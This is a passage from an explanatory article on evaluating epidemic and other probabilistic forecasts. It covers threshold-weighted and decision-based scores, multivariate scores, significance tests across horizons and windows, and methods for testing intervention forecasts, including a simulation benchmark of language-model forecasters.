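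| | Outbreak below 500 | Outbreak of 600 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Exaggerated | 36 | 16 | 32 |

A forecaster who exaggerates still gets the better score when a large outbreak occurs, but is now penalized for false alarms. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses this score for extreme weather. The score gives no penalty if the forecast and the outcome both stay below the threshold.

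Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasts that consist of a single number, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since provided scores that emphasise extremes without encouraging exaggeration. Evaluators can also safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by checking how often a large outbreak followed when a forecaster gave it a probability above 0.5.

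Threshold weighting discards information about the rest of the distribution. In the simulation, the ideal forecast and the long-run distribution are much harder to tell apart on the threshold-weighted score than on the ordinary CRPS. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests using weighted scores generally identified the better of two forecasts no more often than tests using unweighted scores, even when the interest was in extremes. Threshold weighting can therefore express what a user cares about, but it can't make up for a shortage of extreme events.

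### Scoring the decisions that forecasts lead to

We can also build a score from a decision problem. We find the best action according to the forecast, and the score is the loss that this action would have caused given what happened. Such a score is always proper, because an honest report leads to the action that the forecaster expects to be best. Conversely, every proper score is the loss from some decision problem, as *Proper Calibeating* (2026) sets out.

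Gerding and colleagues score a forecast by how well it guides the division of a limited medical resource between places. If $K$ units are available, the best division gives every place the same forecast probability of having enough. The allocation score is the unmet need that results from dividing the units this way based on the forecast, minus the unmet need that would have remained with perfect foresight.

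Suppose a forecast leads a planner to send 2 of 10 units to one town and 8 to another, and the towns then need 1 and 10. The second town is 2 units short. The towns needed 11 units in total, so 1 unit of that shortage was unavoidable, and the allocation score is the remaining 1. In Gerding and colleagues' example, a forecast with twice the need in both towns leads to the same division and gets the same score. The allocation score therefore depends on whether the forecaster got the relative needs right, while the WIS also penalises errors in their absolute size.

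They applied both scores to forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions, made 14 days ahead for all 50 US states and Washington, DC, during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They assumed that each admission required one unit of a resource and that 15,000 units were available, which was too few at the peak and more than enough before and after it. For 3 January 2022, near the peak, the rankings of ten models differed considerably:

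| Model | Allocation score | Rank | Mean WIS | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 1 | 133 | 4 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 3 | 91 | 1 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 8 | 102 | 2 |

JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer than CU-select's to the actual counts in many states, but using them to divide a fixed supply would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which mattered less for dividing the supply.

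The rankings were more alike over 13 weeks. The same four models ranked highest on both scores, but the model with the best WIS ranked fourth on allocation. Dividing the supply in proportion to population would have left less avoidable unmet need than following any individual model. Only the hub's main ensemble, which combined the models, did better than the population split.

This was a hypothetical exercise, and the forecasters did not know they would be scored this way. Gerding and colleagues also had to construct full distributions from the submitted quantiles, and they acknowledge that doing so afterwards makes the score improper. They suggest that a hub announce the rule beforehand and collect the allocations directly. The method also excludes vaccines and anything else that changes how many people fall ill, because the need would then depend on the allocation. Forecasts of interventions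 have this problem, since nobody observes what would have happened under the alternative.

### What a score assumes about costs

A simpler decision is whether to prepare for a severe flu season. Preparing costs $C$, and failing to prepare for a severe season causes a loss of $L$. To minimize expected cost, a health department should prepare if the forecast probability of a severe season is above $C/L$. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts by how much they would have saved compared with relying on the historical frequency of severe seasons. A score of 1 means the forecast would have saved as much as perfect foresight, and a negative score means that relying on the historical frequency would have cost less.

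One study tested models from the CDC's flu forecasting exercise over seven seasons. The model with the highest value, averaged over cost ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, ranked second to last on a version of the logarithmic score. But only one of the seven seasons was severe, and for that season the model gave a probability of 0.545 that it would be severe, higher than for any other season. That one forecast accounts for much of the result, so the study is better evidence that rankings can change with the measure used than that this model is the best.

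Weather forecasts provide much more data. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one across Europe in 2021. Fifteen days ahead, the two had similar CRPS for temperature. When the forecasts were used to decide whether to protect crops from frost, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy plants but up to 11% higher for more sensitive ones. The costs were invented, and each model was checked against a different dataset of the actual weather, which may explain part of the difference. In epidemic forecasting, *From metric to action* finds that COVID-19 case forecasts from combinations of models were often, but not always, the most valuable to decision-makers.

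Ordinary scores have costs built in too. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, work out which ones. Let $c = C/L$. Measured against the best action in hindsight, and in units of $L$, preparing unnecessarily wastes $c$ and failing to prepare for a severe season costs $1-c$. If a severe season occurs, a department that relied on a forecast of $p$ will have been unprepared if $c$ is $p$ or higher. Adding up its losses over all values of $c$ and doubling the result gives

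$$2\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = (1-p)^2,$$

which is the Brier score. The same calculation gives $p^2$ for a normal season. The Brier score therefore gives every cost ratio equal weight. The logarithmic score weights each ratio by $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0 or 1, where one kind of mistake costs almost nothing.

The CRPS adds up Brier scores, so it gives equal weight to every cost ratio and every threshold. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for a hub whose forecasts have many users. A hospital with 331 intensive care beds has a narrower interest, and could score forecasts only by the probability they gave to 332 or more patients.

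Schneider and colleagues propose weighting the cost ratios by how likely each is to apply to the user. Suppose a health department knows only that its ratio is between 0.05 and 0.2. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 for a severe season have very different Brier scores, but both would lead the department to prepare, so it should score them equally. A forecast of 0.1 is different because the department would prepare if its ratio were 0.05 but not if it were 0.2.

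## How are two forecasts compared over a whole window?

Forecasters usually predict several dates at once, such as each of the next four weeks. The simplest way to compare two forecasts is to score each date separately, for example with the CRPS, and average the scores for each forecast. The average is still proper if evaluators fix the weight of each date in advance.

### Large counts dominate the average

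Suppose weekly hospital admissions turn out to be 20, 50, 200 and 1,000. Two forecasters each gave a single number per week, so the CRPS of each forecast is its absolute error.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual admissions | 20 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | |
| P's forecast | 22 | 55 | 220 | 800 | |
| Q's forecast | 40 | 100 | 240 | 900 | |
| P's error | 2 | 5 | 20 | 200 | 56.75 |
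| Q's error | 20 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 52.5 |

Q has the lower total error, even though it predicted twice the actual number in the first two weeks. P was within 10% in three of the four weeks, but week 4 accounts for 88% of its total error.

Dividing each error by that week's admissions reverses the result, with an average error of 12.5% for P and 57.5% for Q. But this makes the score improper, as does any weight that depends on the outcome. Here it encourages forecasts that are too low. For example, suppose a forecaster believes there will be 10 admissions with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.7. The expected relative error is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for reporting the median, 100, and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for reporting 10, so the forecaster expects a better score from reporting 10.

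Dividing by something known before the forecast, such as the typical weekly change in past data, is safer. Two large forecasting competitions, M4 and M5, used scaled versions of the interval score and the pinball loss, according to Bracher and colleagues. This scaling lets evaluators combine scores from a small town and a large city. But if evaluators use the same divisor for all four weeks, Q still wins.

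Another option is to take logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. The CRPS remains proper, since a forecaster's beliefs about admissions determine their beliefs about the logarithm of admissions. On this scale, P's average error is 0.13 and Q's is 0.42. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023) recommends this approach for epidemics and calls the resulting score a probabilistic version of relative error. The score also measures how well forecasters predicted growth. If admissions double when a forecaster expected no change, the error is ln 2, whether admissions started at 50 or 5,000. Because zero has no logarithm, the paper adds 1 to every count before taking logarithms.

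Evaluators can also give dates different weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four weeks, the average error in admissions is 26.3 for P and 41 for Q.

Later dates can dominate the average error even when the outcome doesn't grow, because they are harder to predict. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2024) estimate that the 80% interval around a mid-September forecast of German economic growth extends about 0.35 percentage points either side for the current year and about 2 points for the next. An unweighted average of the two years' errors would therefore mostly measure skill at predicting next year.

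The scale should depend on what the forecast is for. A hospital that must find a bed for every patient has good reason to prefer Q, who was 100 admissions closer in the busiest week. A researcher who wants to know which model best captures the spread of a disease would probably prefer the logarithmic scale, on which P scores better.

### Links between dates

An average of single-date scores can't detect errors in how a forecast links outcomes on different dates, however evaluators weight those dates. Each score uses only the marginal distribution for its own date, so two forecasts with the same marginals always get the same average.

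Three forecasters agree that a clinic is equally likely to have 0 or 100 patients in each of two weeks. One says that both weeks will have the same number, another that the weeks are independent, and the third that exactly one week will have 100 patients. If both weeks have 100 patients, all three forecasters get a CRPS of 25 for each week.

The energy score extends the CRPS to whole trajectories. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent trajectories from the forecast $F$, and $y$ is the observed one, it is

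$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y) = E\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all dates. With one date, the formula reduces to the CRPS.

Half the trajectories from the forecaster who expected the weeks to be alike match the outcome exactly, and the other half are $\sqrt{100^2+100^2} = 141.4$ away, so the average distance is 70.7. Two random trajectories from this forecast are also 70.7 apart on average. The energy score is therefore 70.7 − 70.7/2, or about 35.4.

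The variogram score concentrates on differences between dates. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, give it as

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Big(E|X_i-X_j|^p - |y_i-y_j|^p\Big)^2,$$

where $X_i$ and $y_i$ are the predicted and observed values on date $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight for a pair of dates. The power $p$ can be any positive number. In the example, with $p = 1$ and the pair of weeks counted once, the observed difference is zero. The independent forecast has an expected difference of 50, so its score is 50² = 2,500.

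| Forecast | CRPS in each week | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks alike | 25 | 35.4 | 0 |
| Weeks independent | 25 | 42.7 | 2,500 |
| Exactly one busy week | 25 | 64.6 | 10,000 |

The energy score separates these forecasts clearly because the example is extreme. With smoother distributions, it can be insensitive to dependence between dates. Suppose the outcomes on two dates follow normal distributions with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. A forecaster who gets both marginals right but treats the dates as independent has an expected energy score only 2.9% worse than the ideal. A forecaster who has the correct correlation but is a quarter of a standard deviation too high on both dates would score about as badly. A small bias can therefore offset a large improvement in how a model represents dependence between dates.

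The variogram score has the opposite weakness, since a constant bias doesn't affect it. If the forecaster who expected similar weeks had predicted 500 patients in both weeks or 600 in both, the variogram score would still be a perfect 0, while the energy score would rise from 35.4 to 601. The variogram score also doesn't depend on the direction of change, so a forecaster who is certain that the number of patients will rise from 0 to 100 gets a score of 0 even if it falls from 100 to 0.

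It therefore makes sense to report both scores, as Yao and colleagues do for their trajectory model. Large counts can dominate either score, so evaluators can take logarithms of the counts first, as with the CRPS.

### Scoring a summary of the path

If a planner mainly needs to know the peak, evaluators can use the CRPS to compare the ensemble's distribution of peaks with the observed peak. Pic and colleagues call this the transformation principle. The score is proper for any summary chosen in advance, because a forecaster's beliefs about whole paths determine their beliefs about the summary.

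In the earlier hospital example, the forecast has five equally likely trajectories, four that peak at 120 patients and one that peaks at 60. Suppose this forecast is correct, and a second forecast has the same weekly distributions but treats the weeks as independent. The two forecasts get identical weekly scores, but for the peak, the expected CRPS is 9.6 for the correct forecast and 11.8 for the independent one.

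Scoring the total over the window works in the same way. In the clinic example, the total was 200. The CRPS for the total is 50 for the forecaster who expected similar weeks, 62.5 for the one who assumed independence, and 100 for the one who expected exactly one busy week. Scoring only the expected total would not distinguish the three forecasters, because they all expected 100.

Evaluators can even score the date of the first bed shortage, as long as they decide how to treat trajectories without one. In a six-week forecast, they could record "no shortage by week 6" as week 7 in both the forecast and the outcome.

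A score for one summary ignores the rest of the forecast. A forecaster can predict the size of the peak perfectly and put it in the wrong month. Pic and colleagues' aggregation principle partly solves this by adding up proper scores for several summaries, using fixed weights. The variogram score, for example, adds up squared errors for the differences in outcome between pairs of dates. But a sum can hide which part of the forecast failed, so the separate scores are worth publishing too.

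### A comparison of COVID-19 variant forecasts

*Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) used the energy score to compare models that predict which variants of the COVID-19 virus are circulating. Laboratories often take weeks to sequence a sample, so the models have to estimate the recent past as well as the future.

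MacArthur and colleagues tested 12 models that let trends differ between places while sharing information between them, along with a baseline that made the same prediction everywhere. The test covered the 50 US states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. For each of 106 weekly forecast dates, from August 2022 to August 2024, the models used only the data available at the time. They made predictions for 42 days, from 31 days before the forecast date to 10 days after it. MacArthur and colleagues scored the predictions against the data available 91 days later.

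| Model | Mean energy score | Median energy score | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.739 | 1.257 | 0.268 |
| Linear trend, correlated variants | 2.277 | 1.199 | 0.262 |
| Cubic trend, correlated variants, extra variation in counts | 1.998 | 1.205 | 0.264 |
| Cubic trend, independent variants with equal variance | 3.046 | 1.314 | 0.275 |

Of the 13 models, the one in the third row had the best mean energy score, 27% below the baseline's. But the linear model in the second row had the best median, and another linear model had the best mean Brier score (0.261). MacArthur and colleagues explain that every model failed badly in some places and on some dates, and these failures affect the mean much more than the median. The Brier score used only each model's average prediction, so it did not reflect the uncertainty around that prediction.

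The size of the counts probably matters too. The energy score compared numbers of samples, so an error of 10 percentage points is about 10 samples for a state that sequenced 100 that day, but only one for a state that sequenced 10. Laboratories across the country sequenced an average of about 2,900 samples a day in 2022 and 265 in 2024. The mean energy score therefore gives more weight to the early part of the study and to states with more data. The Brier score avoids this because it compared proportions.

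Although the comparison covers a 42-day window, it does not test links between dates. Each energy score measures the distance between predicted and observed counts of all the variants in one place on one day, and MacArthur and colleagues then average over days. A model could therefore get the links between variants right and the links between days wrong without any penalty. (Their printed formula also leaves out the square root in the distance. This is probably a misprint, because without the root the energy score would reduce to the squared error of the mean and ignore uncertainty altogether.)

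Each of the 13 models, including the baseline, had the best score on at least one of the 106 forecast dates, so choosing the right date could have made any of them look best.

### Is the difference more than chance?

The standard test for a single horizon is the Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995. For each of $n$ forecasts, we subtract one forecaster's penalty from the other's. If $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat\sigma$ is its estimated long-run standard deviation, explained below, the test statistic is

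$$\mathrm{DM} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma}.$$

If the forecasters are equally good and $n$ is large, this statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below $-1.96$ is significant at the 5% level.

Successive differences are usually correlated. Two four-week forecasts made a week apart cover three of the same weeks, so unexpected events in those weeks affect both. The long-run variance accounts for this by taking the ordinary variance and adding twice the sum of the covariances between differences one week apart, two weeks apart and so on.

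Suppose 40 weekly differences have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. If they are independent, the statistic is 2.1, which is significant. If the correlation is 0.5 for adjacent weeks and halves with each further week, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance, and the statistic falls to 1.2, which is not significant.

With short records, the test result can depend on how the analyst estimates this variance. In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) compared professional forecasters' estimates of current US economic growth with a simple no-change forecast over 40 quarters. Three standard versions of the test found a significant difference at the 5% level, but four versions designed to be more reliable in short samples did not. Shin and Schor recommend trusting those four when the two groups disagree, because the standard versions too often find false differences in short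 samples. An epidemic forecaster with 40 weeks of scores faces the same problem.

Adding horizons provides less new evidence than it might seem. Krüger and Plett point out that forecast errors are generally dependent when the periods between forecast and outcome overlap. Forecasting at four horizons each week for 40 weeks gives 160 scores, but one unexpected outbreak can affect many of them.

### Better at every horizon or better on average

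Testing each horizon separately can give a confusing answer, such as one forecaster being significantly better two and five weeks ahead and the other three weeks ahead. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, warns that with enough horizons, even the true model will probably lose at one of them by chance. He proposes testing all the horizons together and distinguishes two meanings of "better". Let $\mu_h$ be Q's expected penalty minus P's at horizon $h$. P is uniformly better if

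$$\min_h \mu_h > 0,$$

and better on average if

$$\sum_h w_h\mu_h > 0,$$

where the weights $w_h$ add up to 1.

If P's advantage at four successive horizons is 3, 2, −1 and −2, neither forecaster is uniformly better. With equal weights, P is better by 0.5 on average. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which favour the later horizons, Q is better by 0.4. Whether a forecaster is uniformly better doesn't depend on the weights, but few forecasters will meet that standard.

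Quaedvlieg's test of uniform superiority uses the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano statistics for the different horizons. *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2023) shows that the test finds superiority far too often. Its critical value assumes that the forecasters are equally good at every horizon, in which case the smallest statistic is usually low. With two independent horizons, the smallest statistic then has only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.76. But if P is much better at one horizon and merely equal at the other, the smallest statistic will almost always be the one for the horizon where they are equal, which has a 22% chance of exceeding 0.76.

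With the correction, P must pass the ordinary one-sided test at every horizon, so at the 5% level each statistic must exceed 1.64. Monschang and colleagues reanalysed two economic series for which Quaedvlieg had found uniform superiority for every maximum horizon from 2 to 24 months. With the corrected critical value, uniform superiority was significant only when the maximum horizon was two months.

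A health department that knows how much each horizon matters should usually test the weighted average. Uniform superiority is more relevant to a forecasting hub whose users need different horizons.

### Searching for the best window

A forecaster may be better only some of the time, for example when an epidemic is growing quickly, and an average over several years could hide this. But searching the scores for a good period and then applying an ordinary test to it is misleading. If two forecasters are equally good and somebody tests ten independent windows at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one window shows a significant difference.

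In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined whether data on individual prices ever improve forecasts of UK inflation. For each month and horizon, they subtracted the absolute error of the forecast that used these data from that of a benchmark. They then searched every run of 6 to 12 months at each of 24 horizons, which gave 34,776 combinations from only 215 months of data. They developed a scan test that accounts for this search.

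For a run of $L$ months, let $S$ be the sum of the differences and $V$ the sum of their squared deviations from the run's average. The test statistic is the largest value, over all the combinations, of

$$\frac{S}{L^{0.4}\,V^{0.1}}.$$

The usual statistic divides by $V^{0.5}$, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this gave too many false positives in runs this short.

To estimate how large the maximum could be by chance, the test multiplies the deviations by random numbers with an average of zero and repeats the whole search thousands of times. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions with a higher maximum than the real data. The test therefore compares the best window in the data with the best window from each repetition, rather than with a typical window.

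The scan tests supported combining the price-data forecast with two others. But a significant result means only that a forecast was better in some months or at some horizons, so two forecasts can each significantly beat the other. The scan test is useful for deciding which forecasts to combine, but it can't identify the better one overall.

Chen and colleagues also use a test that averages over all horizons within a window chosen in advance. They found that the price data improved the combined forecast after 2020 but not before. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, because individual prices should matter more after large economic shocks. But anyone choosing 2020 as the dividing line in 2026 already knew that inflation had surged afterwards, so forecasts of the next surge would be a stronger test.

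Even a rule agreed beforehand leads to the forecaster's dilemma if it selects the window by the outcome, for example by scoring only the weeks with more than 500 admissions. A hub interested in the busiest weeks can instead score the predicted size and date of the peak over the whole season.

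## How can an intervention forecast be tested when only one outcome is ever observed?

Scoring rules compare a forecast with what happened, but an intervention forecast describes at least one course of events that never happens. If a city vaccinates, nobody observes the epidemic it would have had without vaccination. The planned intervention may not happen either, since the city might aim to vaccinate 50% of people and reach only 40%. The two main approaches are to estimate the missing outcomes from places or patients whose conditions differed, or to test forecasters on simulated worlds that can be run both with and without the intervention.

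### Model error and scenario error

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a scenario projection and the observed outcome into two parts. Let $M(x)$ be the model's projection under condition $x$, such as a level of vaccination coverage, and let $Y(x)$ be what would really happen under it. If the scenario assumed $x_i$ and the actual condition was $x^*$, then

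$$M(x_i) - Y(x^*) = \underbrace{M(x_i) - Y(x_i)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{Y(x_i) - Y(x^*)}_{\text{scenario error}}.$$

Suppose a model projects a season's hospital admissions at 30% and 50% coverage, but actual coverage is 40%, with 900 admissions. Because the example is invented, we also know how many admissions there would have been at 30% and 50%.

| Assumed coverage | Projected admissions | True admissions at that coverage | Model error | Scenario error | Visible gap |
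|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,400 | 1,200 | +200 | +300 | +500 |
| 50% | 900 | 600 | +300 | −300 | 0 |

The projection for 50% coverage matches the observed 900 exactly, but only because its two errors cancel. It was 300 too high for the conditions it described. Howerton and Lessler propose also reporting a "total error", which is the sum of the absolute values of the two errors. This total is 600 for the 50% coverage projection, compared with 500 for the first projection.

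They argue that model error matters most, because people make decisions using the projections for the assumed conditions. For a choice between the two coverage levels, we can also look at the difference between the model errors, which is the error in the predicted effect. The model predicts that higher coverage would prevent 500 admissions, but it would actually prevent 600. If the model's projections had been 250 admissions too high in both scenarios, it would have predicted the effect correctly.

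Modellers can remove the scenario error by rerunning the model with the actual coverage of 40%, but this tests the model only at that coverage. It can't distinguish between two models that both give the correct 900 admissions at 40% but differ at other levels. For example, one might correctly project 1,200 admissions at 30% coverage and 600 at 50%, while the other projects 950 and 850 and so misses most of the benefit of vaccination.

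### Three ways to estimate the model error

The simplest approach is to score only the scenarios whose assumptions turned out to be close to reality, as a 2023 evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did. Evaluators have to decide how close a match to require, and any remaining difference in conditions counts as model error. A strict rule may leave no scenarios to score. The results also apply only to the scenarios that were scored, which may not include the one a planner rejected.

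Another approach uses differences between places. If each US state reached a different level of coverage, modellers can rerun their model at every state's actual coverage and calculate its error there. They then fit a curve relating error to coverage and use it to estimate the errors at 30% and 50%. This assumes that a state's coverage is unrelated to other causes of model error. It also relies on modellers not to use anything they have learned since their original projections when they rerun their models. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simplified stand-in for each model beforehand that could supply projections for any coverage level.

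The remaining approach is to estimate the missing outcomes. An evaluator fits a statistical model of how admissions actually varied with coverage across states, uses it to estimate each state's admissions at 30% and 50% coverage, and compares the projections with those estimates. Climate scientists have used a similar method to assess old temperature projections. Confounding can bias these estimates. If states with older populations have both higher coverage and more admissions, a statistical model that leaves out age will make vaccination look less effective than it is. A correct projection for 50% coverage would then appear too optimistic. The method is also easier to apply to a season's total than to weekly counts, so it is less suited to questions about peaks.

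Howerton and Lessler tested all three approaches on simulated epidemics in 50 places. Each case initially infected between two and three others, depending on the place, and actual coverage was a random value between 30% and 50%. The projection models used the same type of equations as the simulations, but with slightly wrong values for how fast the disease spread and how unevenly people mixed. Because the epidemics were simulated, the researchers could also calculate the true outcomes at 30% and 50% coverage.

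Scoring each place on the scenario closer to its actual coverage, either 30% or 50%, biased the results, even though the gap averaged only five percentage points. Coverage was never below 30%, so outbreaks were smaller than they would have been at exactly 30%, and the projections for that scenario looked too high. The projections for 50% looked too low because outbreaks were larger than they would have been at exactly 50%.

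The other two approaches were more accurate. When the researchers fitted the errors directly, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated errors from the true ones in 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario. That number fell to 10 when they estimated the missing outcomes. Estimating the outcomes worked less well where the disease spread fastest, because the statistical model did not fully capture how outbreak size depends on coverage. The statistical model also needed the disease's rate of spread in each place as an input. Without it, the estimated errors varied far too widely.

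Howerton and Lessler still recommend estimating the missing outcomes in most cases, because this can draw on established methods for inferring causes from data. They prefer fitting the errors when the projection models capture something that a statistical model would miss, such as herd immunity, and suggest doing both if possible. Estimating outcomes has the advantage that all the models are compared with the same estimates, so any mistake shifts their errors equally. But an equal shift can still reverse a ranking. If two models have true errors of +30 and −10 and the estimated outcome is 30 too high, their errors will appear to be 0 and −40, and the worse model will be ranked first.

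The test conditions were favourable. Coverage was random, so it was unrelated to age, income or anything else that affects an epidemic. The researchers knew the exact speed of spread and used models that were nearly right. They scored only single-number projections, so the study does not show how well these approaches would work for a threshold probability or a worst-case bound. For real exercises, they advise choosing conditions measurable on a continuous scale, making sure that places differ enough, and writing the evaluation plan before the results arrive.

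### Reweighting patients who followed the strategy

Doctors face the same problem when they predict a patient's risk with and without a treatment. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) shows how to test such predictions using records of patients whose doctors chose their treatment as usual.

Suppose 80 of 100 high-risk patients get a treatment, and 20 of 100 low-risk patients do. If nobody were treated, half of the high-risk patients and a tenth of the low-risk patients would die, or 30% overall. But the 100 untreated patients include only 20 who are high-risk and 80 who are low-risk, so 10 + 8 = 18 of them die. Judged against those deaths, a forecaster who correctly predicted a 30% death rate without treatment would seem far too pessimistic.

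The solution is to weight each untreated patient by one divided by the probability that such a patient goes untreated. High-risk patients get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and low-risk patients get 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted number of deaths is 10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 60 out of 200, or 30%.

Patients can also start or stop treatment later. Keogh and van Geloven stop following a patient as soon as their treatment departs from the strategy under test, and update the weights over time. A patient who has followed the strategy up to visit $k$ has the weight

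$$W_k = \prod_{s=0}^{k} \frac{1}{P(\text{follows the strategy at visit } s \mid \text{history})}.$$

The Brier score and other standard measures are then calculated using these weights. The method requires the records to include everything that affected both treatment and outcome. It also requires that every kind of patient had some chance of following the strategy, and that the treatment in the records matches the one in the forecast.

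To test the method, Keogh and van Geloven simulated 1,000 datasets of 3,000 people with five visits each. They also simulated what would have happened to the same people if everyone had followed the strategy, so they knew the right answer. The table shows the ratio of observed to predicted risk for a strategy of never treating, where 1 means the average prediction was right.

| | True ratio | Weighted estimate | Using only people who were never treated |
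|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction model | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.145 |
| Model that predicts too much risk | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.973 |

Selecting only people who were never treated made the accurate model look bad and the inaccurate one look nearly accurate. This happens because deaths are overrepresented in that group. People who die early have no chance to start treatment later, while many survivors do start and drop out of the group.

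When the researchers deliberately broke one of the method's assumptions, the weighted estimates became biased too. They were still less biased than those from the simple selection in 58 of 64 comparisons, and in 52 of 64 with a different type of risk model.

Keogh and van Geloven also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for liver transplants. Their models predicted that the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The ratios of observed to predicted risk were 0.983 and 1.060, respectively, so the average predictions were close. But the models distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients much better when predicting risk without a transplant than with one. No perfect dataset exists to confirm these results, as one did in the simulation.

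This method is harder to use for epidemics because one person's vaccination protects others. The outcome for an unvaccinated person in a vaccinated town does not show what would happen if nobody were vaccinated. The evaluator would have to weight whole towns instead of people, and may have a few dozen towns instead of thousands of patients, with some of that data going unused. In the simulation, testing the strategy of treating everybody from the start left an average of only 534 of about 1,980 events to analyse.

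### Replaying simulated worlds

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, studied counterfactual forecasts in a programme called FOCUS. These forecasts are statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) gives the example of a review concluding that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. Organisations often base their future practice on such conclusions, but there had been little research into whether they are accurate. Since nobody can rerun real history, IARPA tested forecasting methods by having hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

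Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use the same idea to test AI language models. They ran three simulators: a city-building game, a strategy game with five computer-controlled civilisations, and an epidemic model called Starsim. They paused each simulated world at one point, called a snapshot, and wrote a text report of its history and current state. Given this report, the language models forecast what would happen next. The researchers then continued the world from the snapshot 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city had an earthquake in 200 of the 1,000 replays, they took the true probability to be 0.2.

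Replays make it possible to score a forecast against a probability instead of a single outcome. The excess score is the forecast's expected penalty minus the expected penalty for the true distribution. For the Brier score, this is $(f-q)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $q$ is the share of replays in which the event happened. The excess CRPS works the same way for counts, using the quantiles the language models supplied.

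Replays greatly reduce the data needed to compare forecasts. Suppose an outbreak has a 0.2 chance of filling a hospital, and two forecasters put that chance at 0.2 and 0.3. Their excess Brier scores are 0 and 0.01. With real outcomes, the second forecaster would score better whenever the hospital filled up, and it would take about 250 independent outbreaks for the expected difference in their average scores to reach twice its standard error.

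### The vaccination test

Lee and colleagues tested forecasts of an intervention by using Starsim to simulate four epidemics, each among 5,000 people. An infected person initially infected about 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 or 3.9 others, depending on the epidemic. The report gave the disease's features and the number of infections up to day 20. On day 21, 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive a vaccine that cut their risk of infection at each exposure by 95%. The language models answered 24 questions in all, forecasting the number of new infections by day 40 and by day 60 for each epidemic and level of vaccination.

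The researchers divided the excess CRPS by 200 people for day 40 and 300 people for day 60, to put the two horizons on a similar scale. Averaged over 23 language models, the normalised error was 1.08 at 25% coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 0.34 at 90%. It might seem that stronger interventions are easier to forecast. But they also leave fewer infections to be wrong about, as the results for day 40 show:

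| Coverage | Normalised error, both horizons | Mean excess CRPS by day 40 | Median new infections by day 40, averaged over the four epidemics | Excess as a share of infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.08 | 239 people | 1,240 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 142 people | 706 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.34 | 78 people | 149 | 52% |

Relative to the size of the outbreak, the forecasts were worst at 90% coverage. The effect of the horizon also depends on the scale. The mean excess CRPS rose from 153 people at day 40 to 191 at day 60, and 19 of the 23 language models did worse at day 60. But if we divide the day 40 mean by 200 and the day 60 mean by 300, the error falls from 0.77 to 0.64.

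A reference forecast that ignored the vaccine had a normalised error of 2.86, and all 23 models had lower errors. Their average errors ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.82 for the much older DeepSeek V3, a tenfold difference. More capable models generally did better. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, so the results may understate what the models could do with more computation.

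These scores measure forecasts of the outcome with the vaccine, not forecasts of the vaccine's effect. A forecaster who predicted 300 too many infections both with and without vaccination would score badly despite predicting the effect correctly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. Because their simulator supplies outcomes for both conditions, they could test forecasts of the effect directly, for example by asking for the difference in average infections and comparing the answer with the replays.

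### Rare events and upper quantiles

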